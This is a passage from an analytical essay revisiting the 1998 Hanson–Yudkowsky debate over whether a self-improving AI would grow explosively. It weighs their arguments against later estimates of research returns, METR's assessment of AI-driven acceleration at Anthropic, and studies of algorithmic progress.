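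The factory is the most useful of these cases because it translates easily into the engineer's terms. If every doubling of the number of units ever made cuts the labour per unit by a fifth, there is feedback, since more productive workers make units faster and so gain practice faster. But their productivity still rises only as roughly the square root of time. For exponential growth, each doubling would have to cut the labour per unit by half, and an explosion would need an even larger cut.

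The IQ scores are weaker evidence. An IQ score compares a person with other people, and a point is not a fixed quantity of ability. A steady rise in points could therefore reflect steady, slowing or accelerating growth in ability. Hanson's learners, like More's cognitive scientists, also could not redesign their own brains.

In a post on 8 September, Hanson drew three lessons from the long history of human self-improvement: people try the easy big improvements first, the whole economy improves together rather than any one creature, and easy big improvements are very rare. He asked why a seed AI working alone should find a very long stream of them.

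### Flat or sharp

The fullest argument about difficulty came after the official discussion had ended, in a thread called "AI big wins". List members used "big win" to mean a single insight that yields a large jump in ability. Yudkowsky had written that he would expect a breakthrough even without big wins, because positive feedback generally makes a smooth curve either steep or flat. On 24 September Hanson called this muddled. He said that people had long had positive feedback and had long been modifying the designs of AI programs, and that neither fact suggested a break with history.

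Yudkowsky answered in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence, as he had in his reply to More, though he now called efficiency "optimization" and admitted that he could not define intelligence well. He presumed that, with power held constant, the feedback between optimization and intelligence would produce a finite total gain. He called a small total gain a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough.

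Hanson put this into symbols, using P for power, O for optimization and I for intelligence. A prime marks a rate of change, so I' is the speed at which intelligence rises. An AI that spends all its time raising its intelligence achieves I' = C(P, O, I), where C is some function. Two more functions, A and B, give the speed at which it could improve its power and its optimization.

Yudkowsky accepted the translation and extended it into a series. The first gain in intelligence is I'1 = C(P, O, I). The AI then has intelligence I + I'1, so its second gain is I'2 = C(P, O, I + I'1), its third is I'3 = C(P, O, I + I'1 + I'2), and the total improvement is the sum of all the gains. The AI would raise I until it got stuck, then raise O until it got stuck, and keep alternating, with P again held constant.

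In this version the prime means something different. Hanson uses I' for the speed at which intelligence grows, for example in units of intelligence per month, while Yudkowsky uses I'1 for the size of a step. Yudkowsky's series, like his Transcend Point, leaves out how long the step takes.

Yudkowsky also used these terms to forecast that an AI with ten trillion operations a second, human-level optimization and the ability to design program architecture would end up with optimization far beyond the human level and enough intelligence to invent nanotechnology. Ten trillion operations a second is a tenth of the computing power that Moravec thought human performance needed. Yudkowsky gave no values for C that would let anyone check the forecast.

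He did give a mathematical reason for expecting a sharp jump, writing that for any reasonable function f, the solution to y' = f(y) is a curve that is either flat or sharp. This is wrong. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers a rate of improvement proportional to some power of present ability. Ability rises in a straight line if the power is 0, as the square of time if it is a half, and exponentially if it is 1. It becomes infinite at a definite date only if the power is above 1, as in Moravec's equations. For the engineers in the table, the power is about 2 if difficulty is constant, 1 if difficulty rises by 1 percent a step, and 0 if it rises by 2 percent a step.

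For technology as a whole, Yudkowsky preferred an equation in which the rate of progress rises exponentially with the level already reached, the same one Moravec published a year later. Hanson objected that calling a model more realistic was not an argument for it, and that with different constants the equation could take centuries to produce much growth. Yudkowsky dropped the equation that evening as a simple analogy, but he would not let economists' growth models decide the matter. He wrote, "Intelligence is not a factor, it is the equation itself". He seems to have meant that a smarter mind changes the rules by which the other factors produce progress. Even if so, C already has intelligence as an input, so its shape already includes any such change.

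The next day Yudkowsky wrote that he could get flat stretches and jumps out of his series, but saw no realistic way to get steady progress. He argued that an AI cannot use the same trick over and over, and compared this to the old joke about shrinking Usenet, the internet's collection of discussion groups, to a single byte by compressing it repeatedly. A small gain from optimization therefore leads to nothing further. A big gain frees so much computing power that the AI can redesign itself thoroughly, which is likely to bring another big gain.

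Hanson's reply was the clearest statement by either man of their disagreement. He wrote that growth is slower than exponential if C is concave in its third argument, intelligence, and faster than exponential if C is convex. Doubling the AI's intelligence less than doubles the speed at which it improves when C is concave, and more than doubles it when C is convex. Hanson added that even superexponential growth might be very slow for a long time, and that many functions are neither concave nor convex. He asked why a strongly convex C was more realistic.

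He was careful to write "superexponential" and not "infinite", and Ord shows that the two differ. If the rate of improvement equals ability multiplied by its logarithm, ability eventually outgrows every exponential but remains finite at every date.

Yudkowsky answered by reposting the same paragraphs, which contain one argument that Hanson never addressed. Computers and brains run at such different speeds that a jump in an AI's ability could be far too fast for people to notice or far too slow for them to wait for. Yudkowsky thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the jump took just long enough to look like steady progress on a human timescale. This is a good argument about an AI that works alone, but it fails if people take part in every round of improvement, because they then set the pace. Yudkowsky allowed that human programmers might have this effect.

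### The list and the ladder

Within an hour of the repeated paragraphs, Hanson described the mechanism he had in mind. He supposed that an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, with some indication of which are the most promising. He granted Yudkowsky that each idea either fails completely or brings a 10 percent improvement. The AI has to evaluate the ideas and implement the good ones, and it may do both faster as it improves. But it will sensibly begin with the ideas that are easiest and most likely to succeed. Later, it has to evaluate more and more ideas before it finds one that works, and each one takes more work to implement. Hanson therefore asked why the AI's abilities should improve faster than the problems get harder.

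Yudkowsky wrote, "Now _that's_ the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" Hanson pointed out that he had already made it in his first comment on Vinge.

Yudkowsky agreed that improvements get harder for a mind of fixed intelligence. One can run an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code, but it does not keep improving without limit. He expected any given version of an AI either to reach its full potential within a few hours or to get bogged down for centuries. In both cases the programmers would adjust something and run it again. He thought the important thing was the succession of levels of intelligence, and he compared the AI to a climber whose arms get longer at each rung of a ladder. At any one rung the arms grow quickly at first and then less and less. If the climber cannot reach the next rung on the fourth try, the sixteenth is almost certain to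 fail too, and the climber hangs there until a human helps.

He thought that human progress looks steady only because human minds vary so much. Most people are uninspired, a few are creative and an occasional one is a genius, so no bottleneck lasts forever and no breakthrough keeps building on itself. If all physicists had exactly the same brainpower, they would not discover Newtonian gravitation until all of them were Newtons. They would then stay Newtons for centuries, and twentieth-century physics would wait until they were all Einsteins. An AI would be more like this society than like ours, since its intelligence is at a single level. Each new level would bring a spurt of ideas and then a levelling off, as Hanson had described.

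This explains why an AI's progress might come in spurts, but not why a spurt at one level should usually be enough to reach the next, which a hard takeoff requires. Yudkowsky's only real examples were EURISKO and AM, an earlier program of Lenat's, and he cited both as programs that had levelled off.

The ladder also involves a different idea of difficulty. For Hanson, a harder improvement takes more work, and a mind that keeps working on it will succeed. Yudkowsky had told him on 24 September that an AI's present abilities set absolute limits on what it can design. On that view, extra time hardly helps, and all that matters is whether a mind can design something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky's view has some merit, since no amount of time would let a dog design a computer chip. But Hanson's fits the history of AI research better. Researchers no cleverer than their predecessors have kept improving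 AI programs for seventy years, with more people, more experiments and faster machines.

Hanson next applied his argument to the programmers, who have their own list of changes to the AI's basic architecture and try the best ones first. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the levels that the AI pushes itself through, not those that the programmers try. He said that the AI can come up with a new list each time its intelligence jumps, and that if it cannot, the jump was too small. He conceded that the ranked lists probably behave as Hanson said, but he thought that the interaction between the lists and a changing thinker could produce explosive growth.

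Yudkowsky's best reply is that a smarter mind may have a new list of ideas, including easy improvements that the old one missed. Hanson's original argument treats the list as fixed. Hanson granted on 28 September that an AI could add ideas to its list and rank them again, but he said the same was true of many familiar kinds of learning. A student who has learned algebra, for instance, can see methods that were invisible before. Hanson said that such processes had rarely grown faster than exponentially in practice. He accepted that they always had the potential to do so, but asked whether there were any arguments for expecting it in this case.

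Yudkowsky had mistakenly sent two messages, the one that defined the series and the one about the new list, only to Hanson. So subscribers could read Hanson's answer to the new-list argument three days before the argument itself. When Yudkowsky forwarded both messages to the mailing list on 1 October, he did not add a reply to Hanson's question.

Hanson had the stronger argument, since he kept asking for a reason to expect a convex C and never got one. But he did not show that C is concave. A new list makes the next improvement easier, which in the table means moving up a row or two. Moving from 2 percent to 1.5 percent would change little, but moving to 0.5 percent would turn linear growth into an explosion. Experience with schools and factories is a poor guide to the size of that effect, because the learners there kept the same brains. The dispute was about how fast difficulty rises compared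 with ability, which neither man had measured or suggested a way to measure.

### Attempts to measure it

Yudkowsky took up this question fifteen years later in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), asking what returns a mind gets when it reinvests its thinking in making better minds. He reviewed evidence from human evolution, hardware and chess programs, and the disputes over how to interpret it. As the next step, he proposed that people formalise their curves of return on investment, so that each side could state which curves it thinks history rules out. Hanson had requested much the same thing when he asked about the shape of C.

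Thorstad complained in 2024 that defenders of the singularity hypothesis have not supported their assumptions about growth. This is a fair criticism of what Yudkowsky wrote in 1998. It is a weaker objection to the hypothesis itself, because the lack of an argument for an explosion is not evidence against one. Evidence has to come from estimates of the returns, which economists had begun to produce.

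They usually work with a number called the returns to research effort, or r, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research ever put into it doubles. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r is above 1. For the engineer in the table, r is 1 divided by the percentage by which difficulty rises at each step. A rise of 2 percent gives an r of 0.5, and a rise of 0.5 percent gives an r of 2.

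*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates, which fall on both sides of 1. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated about 0.83 for computer chess, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls their study the most detailed to date and treats the evidence for explosive growth in software as inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Their range for vision goes down to 0.73, but their range for language models is entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21.

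If the engineer's first step again takes a month, an r of 1.89 leads to infinity in about 215 months and an r of 1.26 in about 490. The chess figure never does. Chan and colleagues give a more realistic calculation for AI research, based on estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half.

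These figures come from human research, so they show how quickly the ideas on the human list ran out. There is good evidence that some of the easy ones are gone. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from the web pages used as training data, which can only be done once. But the figures cannot show how good a list a much smarter AI would draw up, which was Yudkowsky's point. They also depend on r staying constant, and Hanson had warned that C might bend one way at some levels and the other way at others.

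Tadepalli's own central estimate is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is the ratio of two growth rates. The work AI gets out of a given amount of computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has therefore barely kept pace with the growth in research staff.

Tadepalli also rejects the usual models' assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Those models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. To estimate how fast capability grows, Tadepalli uses how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate.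 That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The resulting estimate of returns for capability is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires the returns to both efficiency and capability to be above 1. If AI needs less computing power for the tasks it can already do but learns few new ones, the remaining human tasks hold research back. If it learns new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computers have to be spread over more work. Yudkowsky's O and I are similar to efficiency and capability, but he expected an AI stuck on one to switch to the other, and to stop only when stuck on both.

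Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the runs. Tadepalli warns that the data are too noisy to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. The runs do show that measuring efficiency progress would help most. An explosion occurred in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

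Even a high r would not be enough if research ran short of computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether extra thought can replace extra experiments. If extra thought is a poor replacement, software alone can produce an explosion only if returns are so high that a constant number of human researchers would produce one too. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. Small experiments need little computing power, but they may not reveal much about what works in the largest models.

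The other constraint is the time each improvement takes. Ord shows that growth can become infinite at a definite date only if the time needed for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. After about 98 months, the engineer who faces constant difficulty has 30 times its starting ability, and each step takes a day. If no step could ever take less than a day, it would go on improving by 1 percent a day and double its ability every 70 days. Growth would be exponential from then on, which would still be a very fast takeoff. If no step could take less than a month, this engineer would never speed up. According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can take three months or more, though companies can also improve a model repeatedly after its main training.

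### Anthropic in 2026

By 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of AI research, so researchers could observe the feedback directly. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

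*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluation group METR, examined whether AI was speeding up the company's progress. A small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

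*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much research labour must have sped up to explain the doubling. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power, so if algorithms alone caused the doubling, they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps up to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or roughly 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

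If that is roughly right, Hanson's mechanism and the shortage of experiments are both at work inside Anthropic. Making researchers ten times as fast has only doubled the pace of progress. Hanson had asked why an AI's abilities should improve faster than the problems get harder. Since the pace still doubled, the abilities appear to have done so for about a year at this one company.

This still does not measure r, which concerns whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and computers, because AI companies have been adding both. "Twice as fast" also means twice as many points a year on an index of benchmark scores, and a point, as with IQ, is not a fixed amount of ability.

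The result also doesn't fit Yudkowsky's prediction that the curve would be either flat or sharp, since a pace that doubles in about a year is neither. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of progress across the field. The best fit was one straight line for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A hyperbola, the curve of a true explosion, fit less well. On these measures, the speed-up looks more like the effect of one new method than the start of a runaway.

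Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. Neither point shows that C is convex, because one doubling of the pace need not lead to another. Chan and colleagues say that estimating r properly would require knowing how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. Most of these data exist only inside the companies. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other AI developers.

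## Does AI advance by a few large insights or many small ones?

Hanson supposed, in describing an AI working through a ranked list of ideas, that each idea that worked would bring a 10 percent improvement. He and Yudkowsky had argued earlier in September 1998 about whether AI progress comes in pieces of that size. On 8 September Hanson wrote that intelligence grows mainly through many small improvements, and that people who write AI programs learn a similar lesson. Yudkowsky replied that the history of AI looked to him like "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He made an exception for fields such as voice recognition, where researchers had the right principles but improvement was slow because their computers were too weak.

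The size of individual insights affects the speed of a takeoff. A hundredfold gain in efficiency can come from two insights worth a factor of ten each, or from about 48 improvements of 10 percent. A project that finds one of the large insights immediately becomes ten times more efficient. If six projects each find eight of the small improvements, each becomes little more than twice as efficient. So an AI working alone could pull far ahead with one good idea if progress comes from large insights, but would have to match the work of a whole field if it comes from small ones.

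John Clark, another member of the list, noticed a gap in this reasoning. He asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson replied on 11 September that he would first need to hear why the rate would rise so much. If progress depends on many small ideas, one clever idea is not enough to cause a sudden jump, but a sufficiently fast worker could still cause one. Yudkowsky later argued that feedback would produce breakthroughs without big wins, so his case did not depend entirely on them.

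### The one-page test

The big wins Yudkowsky cited were HEARSAY II, Marr's work on vision, neural nets, Copycat and EURISKO. On 10 September Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky had rejected analogies but was now drawing one with his own impression of AI's past. He argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, somebody could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He considered this very far from true, so he concluded that AI depended on lots of little insights that take years of reading and experience to accumulate.

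Yudkowsky wrote the page that evening. His summaries come to roughly this:

- HEARSAY II, a speech-understanding system of the 1970s: instead of a hierarchy of procedures with private data, use many little procedures that respond to shared data and change it.
- David Marr's theory of vision: extract simple features from the pixels, then more complex features from the simple ones.
- Neural nets: let a lot of small, trainable elements catch a pattern, so that nobody has to program it explicitly.
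- Copycat, a program that solved analogy puzzles about strings of letters: build an analogy from small links and groups, and let the links between the larger features decide whether it holds together.
- EURISKO: rules of thumb that apply to any subject also apply to rules of thumb, and can therefore improve themselves.

He did not accept that reading such a page should make someone an expert. He wrote that general relativity fits into two sentences: gravity is a curvature of space-time rather than a force, and a falling object follows a straight line through it. Understanding those statements takes years. He called the theory one very complex insight into the very complex structure of science, which consists of many small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones.

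This shows that Hanson's test fails as he stated it, because a page can contain a decisive idea without making its reader competent. But the reader lacks the very background Hanson was talking about. Einstein also needed other people's physics and geometry to find the theory, so the example is a poor model for a machine that gets far ahead of everyone on its own.

Yudkowsky also cited, as support for his view, a new theory by the biologist Orr about the mutations that adapt a species to its surroundings. Orr found that their sizes fit an exponential curve, with few large mutations and many small ones. This finding supports both sides, because on such a curve the largest tenth of the mutations produce about a third of the total change and the rest produce the other two thirds.

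Karpathy has since come close to writing Hanson's page for modern AI. His *microgpt* (2026) is 200 lines of Python that train and run a small language model similar in design to GPT-2. He wrote that they contain the full algorithm and that "Everything else is just efficiency". A reader who understood every line would still be far from able to build a leading model, and much of the gap is efficiency. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, considers nanochat, a fuller program by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the code to the machines and 8 from better data. Most of these factors are the product of many smaller changes,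 as Hanson would have expected.

### Lenat's lesson and the end of Cyc

Hanson also argued that Yudkowsky had ignored what Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, concluded from it. Lenat thought that researchers had already found most of the big insights, and that progress now depended on collecting huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge.

Lenat had learned this from experience. His earlier program AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered the prime numbers and other ideas, then stopped producing interesting results. EURISKO could also invent new rules of thumb, and in 1981 Lenat used it to win a tournament of the space-battle game Traveller, with 96 ships against opponents who typically had about 20 large ones. But he checked its work every morning, removed bad rules and added others, and he gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory. EURISKO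 eventually stopped producing interesting results too. Lenat decided that people avoid this problem because they have an enormous stock of common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter that knowledge into a computer by hand.

Yudkowsky replied, "Lenat's wrong". He said Cyc had failed all its major goals and was making little progress. He accepted that common sense might well be important, but thought a semantic net, a web of labelled links between concepts, obviously could not capture it. In his view, Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many smaller ones.

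Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, estimates that Cyc grew to about 30 million statements and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat expected Cyc to begin learning for itself, by reading and by running its own experiments, once it knew enough. He repeatedly predicted that this was about to happen, but it never did. Cyc became a commercial product instead. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a company called Lucid was using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies.

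A month before Lenat died, Lenat and Marcus (2023) acknowledged in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that large language models had become the most popular approach. They argued that these models were still untrustworthy and that a general AI would need to combine them with something like Cyc. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, also defends it in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, where he says that methods rooted in Cyc, such as ways of representing context, have touched most people's lives. Hanson defended Cyc again in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

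The failure of Cyc is only weak evidence against Hanson's general claim, because Cyc tested just one way of collecting small pieces of knowledge, having people type them in as logical statements. A bigger problem for Hanson is that he borrowed only half of Lenat's view. Lenat believed a system would accumulate knowledge slowly until it reached a threshold and then learn rapidly, which is closer to a takeoff than to the steady growth Hanson had in mind.

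### What became of the five big wins

On 14 September Peter McCluskey objected that the items on Yudkowsky's list were not big wins. He wrote that neural net research had started in the 1940s and that it was still hard to prove that this research had helped progress towards AI. Marr had changed how researchers thought, but McCluskey saw few signs of a sudden effect on the vision software that people used. He dismissed the three programs, HEARSAY II, Copycat and EURISKO, as not worth serious consideration. He wrote that if the advances behind the Singularity were like these, the average person would take a century or so to notice.

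He was right about the three programs, none of which led to today's AI. It developed from neural networks instead. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Marr's summary, in which simple features feed into complex ones, also describes fairly well what image-recognition networks learn to do, although Marr did not expect them to learn it from examples. ChatGPT brought neural networks to wide public attention in late 2022, about eighty years after the research began, so McCluskey's guess of a century was reasonably close if counted from the 1940s.

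Yudkowsky put neural nets on the list but did not expect them to be enough. His own design used them as one component, a "pattern-catcher". When Emmanuel Charpentier suggested building a mind on a neural network, Yudkowsky answered that neural networks had not solved the problem of association, and that abstracting similar features was far more complex than anything they did at the time. He believed the main gap in AI design was symbol formation. Nobody filled that gap with a separate insight. Instead, large networks later picked up usable concepts while learning to predict text.

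In fact, neural nets fit the exception he had made for voice recognition. The principle was right but the computers were too weak, so the insight produced results over decades, as hardware improved and researchers learned how to train larger networks. The size of an insight is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it takes effect. In 1998 nobody on the list could have told from what the programs could do that neural nets would be the most successful of the five.

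Neural nets also settled the quarrel over Lenat in an unexpected way. A language model does need an enormous number of small facts, as he thought, but one large insight made them easy to collect from text, without anyone typing them in. The web pages that supplied most of GPT-2's training text came to about 9 billion tokens, or word fragments, which researchers now consider a small amount.

### Measuring the pieces

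Researchers have recently begun to measure the size of the insights behind language models. According to one estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked whether this came from many small improvements or a few large ones. They removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. In most cases, it needed less than twice as much.

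Small improvements also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the Transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but their combined gain was 7.9. If AI improvements generally behave like this, 48 improvements of 10 percent will fall well short of a hundredfold gain.

The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale, and found two improvements whose gains did. One was replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network for processing text, with the Transformer. At small scale, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach the same performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The other was correcting the rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. Developers had followed the Kaplan rule, which favoured larger models, until a 2022 study of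 a model called Chinchilla found that model size and the amount of training text should grow together.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72 percent |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16 percent |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 times | 12 percent |

The gains multiply to about 3,360. Each gain's share is calculated from its logarithm, so two successive tenfold gains count equally. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in rare changes of architecture separated by long periods of refinement, which is very close to Yudkowsky's "breakthroughs and bottlenecks".

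The exact figures are uncertain. Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000 estimate, notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the experiments used very little compute and that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which might come from better data or from many minor innovations. The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues also stops at 2023. They cite an estimate that the later shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, so there has probably been another large insight since.

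A bigger problem for Yudkowsky is that the Transformer's advantage grew as companies spent more on computing, without anybody having to invent anything further. His 1998 model held computing power constant and let an insight produce a sudden jump in ability. When an advantage grows with computing, one insight can look like a steady stream of them. The researchers calculate that a series of ever larger modern models gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with the LSTM, but nothing after an initial factor of two when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

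Data may matter more than any of the refinements to the Transformer. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, contrasts Llama 2, which learned mostly from random web pages, with Qwen3, which learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining each year's published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. The data gains came from larger collections and better filtering, for example with programs that predict which pages will help a model. This is the sort of patient work that Hanson's theory emphasises, though some of the ideas involved are fairly general.

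Patel and Han warn that filtering may help their small models more than it would help large ones. They also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure for many design changes, which mainly made huge training runs possible by keeping training stable or preventing the machines from running out of memory. I think this is Hanson's best defence against the table.

The Transformer yields a 352-fold gain only when models are trained at the scale of 2023, and reaching that scale took many small inventions. The calculation attributes the whole gain to the Transformer, the one large insight.

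So Yudkowsky was closer to right about the size of the insights, and Hanson about how much else people needed before they could use them. Large insights have also given single projects less of an advantage than either man assumed. Google published the Transformer, and its competitors built on it. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, and Ho notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months while using less training compute. Competitors can easily copy an idea that fits on one page, though they may find it much harder to copy many small tricks in one company's code.

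People still disagree about what this history implies for a takeoff. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself, learning algorithms have improved in efficiency by less than about tenfold since 2018. He infers that researchers quickly get close to the limit of any given approach, so a wholly new approach to AI would need little slow refinement, and the rise to superintelligence could be sudden. He doesn't consider the analogy very strong evidence.

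One possible obstacle, which Josephson identifies in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is that the most important advances may need a lot of computing before anyone can see that they work. The Transformer's advantage was modest at small scale, and an AI might overlook the Transformer's successor in small experiments. Small improvements take little computing to verify. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many of the past improvements in data just by testing them. This partly answers the question Clark asked in 1998, since it gives a reason why the rate of small discoveries might rise sharply.

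## Can the history of growth say anything about a machine that redesigns itself?

Hanson's evidence for gradual progress came from schools, factories, economies and AI research. None of these is a mind that rewrites its own design, and Yudkowsky denied that anyone could learn much about such a mind from them. If Yudkowsky was right, Hanson had very little evidence, but otherwise Yudkowsky needed to explain to the list why his machine would outpace everything that had grown before.

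### Which comparisons count

On 8 September Yudkowsky wrote that nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences. He described human evolution, in which natural selection improved the brain, as "A" being optimised by "B", and a seed AI as "C" optimised by "C". The difference matters because better brains did not make natural selection any better at selecting, whereas an AI that improves itself also improves the thing that will make the next improvement. Yudkowsky thought that even people who took control of their own genes would follow a very different path from the AI. They would be A optimised by B optimised by A, and would presumably have to wait for each new generation to grow up.

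Hanson replied on 10 September that AIs would evolve too, since some designs would reproduce more than others. Yudkowsky answered that a single program that neither reproduces nor undergoes random mutation is not evolving in the biological sense. Hanson's better argument was that human genes had changed little in 50,000 years and that the evolution since then had been cultural. A culture can change itself through what adults choose to teach the young.

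Universities and the printing press are inventions that help people invent, so they fit the description of C optimised by C fairly well. They have existed for centuries, yet in 1998 the world economy still took about fifteen years to double, so a process that improves itself need not be fast. Yudkowsky's distinction still holds in part, because a culture changes what brains know but not the brains themselves, while an AI could change both its knowledge and its design. That is a good reason to expect an AI to improve faster than a culture, but we can't infer from it how much faster.

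Yudkowsky also expressed his point as an equation. Evolution had increased human smartness, which had increased the growth of culture and population, but smartness had never increased itself. For a seed AI, he wrote y' = P(y), meaning that the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. But he said he would bet all his worldly possessions that no AI would follow this equation, which he had offered only to expose the flaws in other people's analogies. He based his forecast on simulating the AI, by which he meant reasoning through how his design would behave.

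On 17 September Hanson tried to find out which comparisons Yudkowsky would accept. He listed biological evolution, the domestication of animals, the growth of cities and the world economy, learning in people and animals, companies adapting to new conditions, science in general, AI research, computer hardware and particular learning programs. If none of these was relevant, he asked, where had Yudkowsky got his theory, did anyone else use it, and what evidence could support it?

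Yudkowsky answered, "None, of course". He said he did not need analogies because he had written a design for a transhuman AI. He said his theory was advanced enough to disprove other forecasts but not to prove his own, and he found nothing wrong with that. He imagined Neanderthals objecting that even a super-Neanderthal would have only so many bananas to pick, however intelligent it was. He also rejected the analogies on his own side, including the argument from Moore's law.

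This was more consistent than his posts of the week before, in which he had cited the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons (early modern humans in Europe), the effects of writing and printing, and the behaviour of existing AI programs. Hanson had pointed out that he was drawing analogies himself. But giving up analogies left him with nothing to test his forecast against. To simulate an AI, he would have to assume how much each redesign helps and how long it takes. Nobody had built the AI, so these assumptions had to come from experience with other programs or from guesswork.

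Yudkowsky had a fair complaint about the alternative. On 11 September he wrote that the argument over Vinge's idea came down either to the dynamics of a specific AI or to "battling analogies", which nobody could resolve. The processes on Hanson's list run at such different speeds that one can support almost any forecast by choosing among them. By Hanson's own figures, the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, while computing power doubled about every two years.

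A sensible rule would be to prefer the cases most like a machine that redesigns itself, so AI research and computer hardware would count for much more than cities and farm animals. Economists later did roughly this when they estimated the returns to research effort, and so did Yudkowsky in 2013. Hanson kept to comparisons with the past and was still defending them in 2008, by then as the "outside view".

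They also needed a measure of intelligence. On 18 September Hanson objected that "a billion times human power" had no clear meaning, since machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He proposed to measure intelligence by the income a thinker can earn, and to use economic growth rates to predict when the change would come. But income is a poor measure here because, in the model Hanson finished twelve days later, the wages of intelligent machines fall as fast as the price of computers. A machine of constant ability would therefore seem to become less intelligent every year.

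### Why one invention rarely speeds up everything

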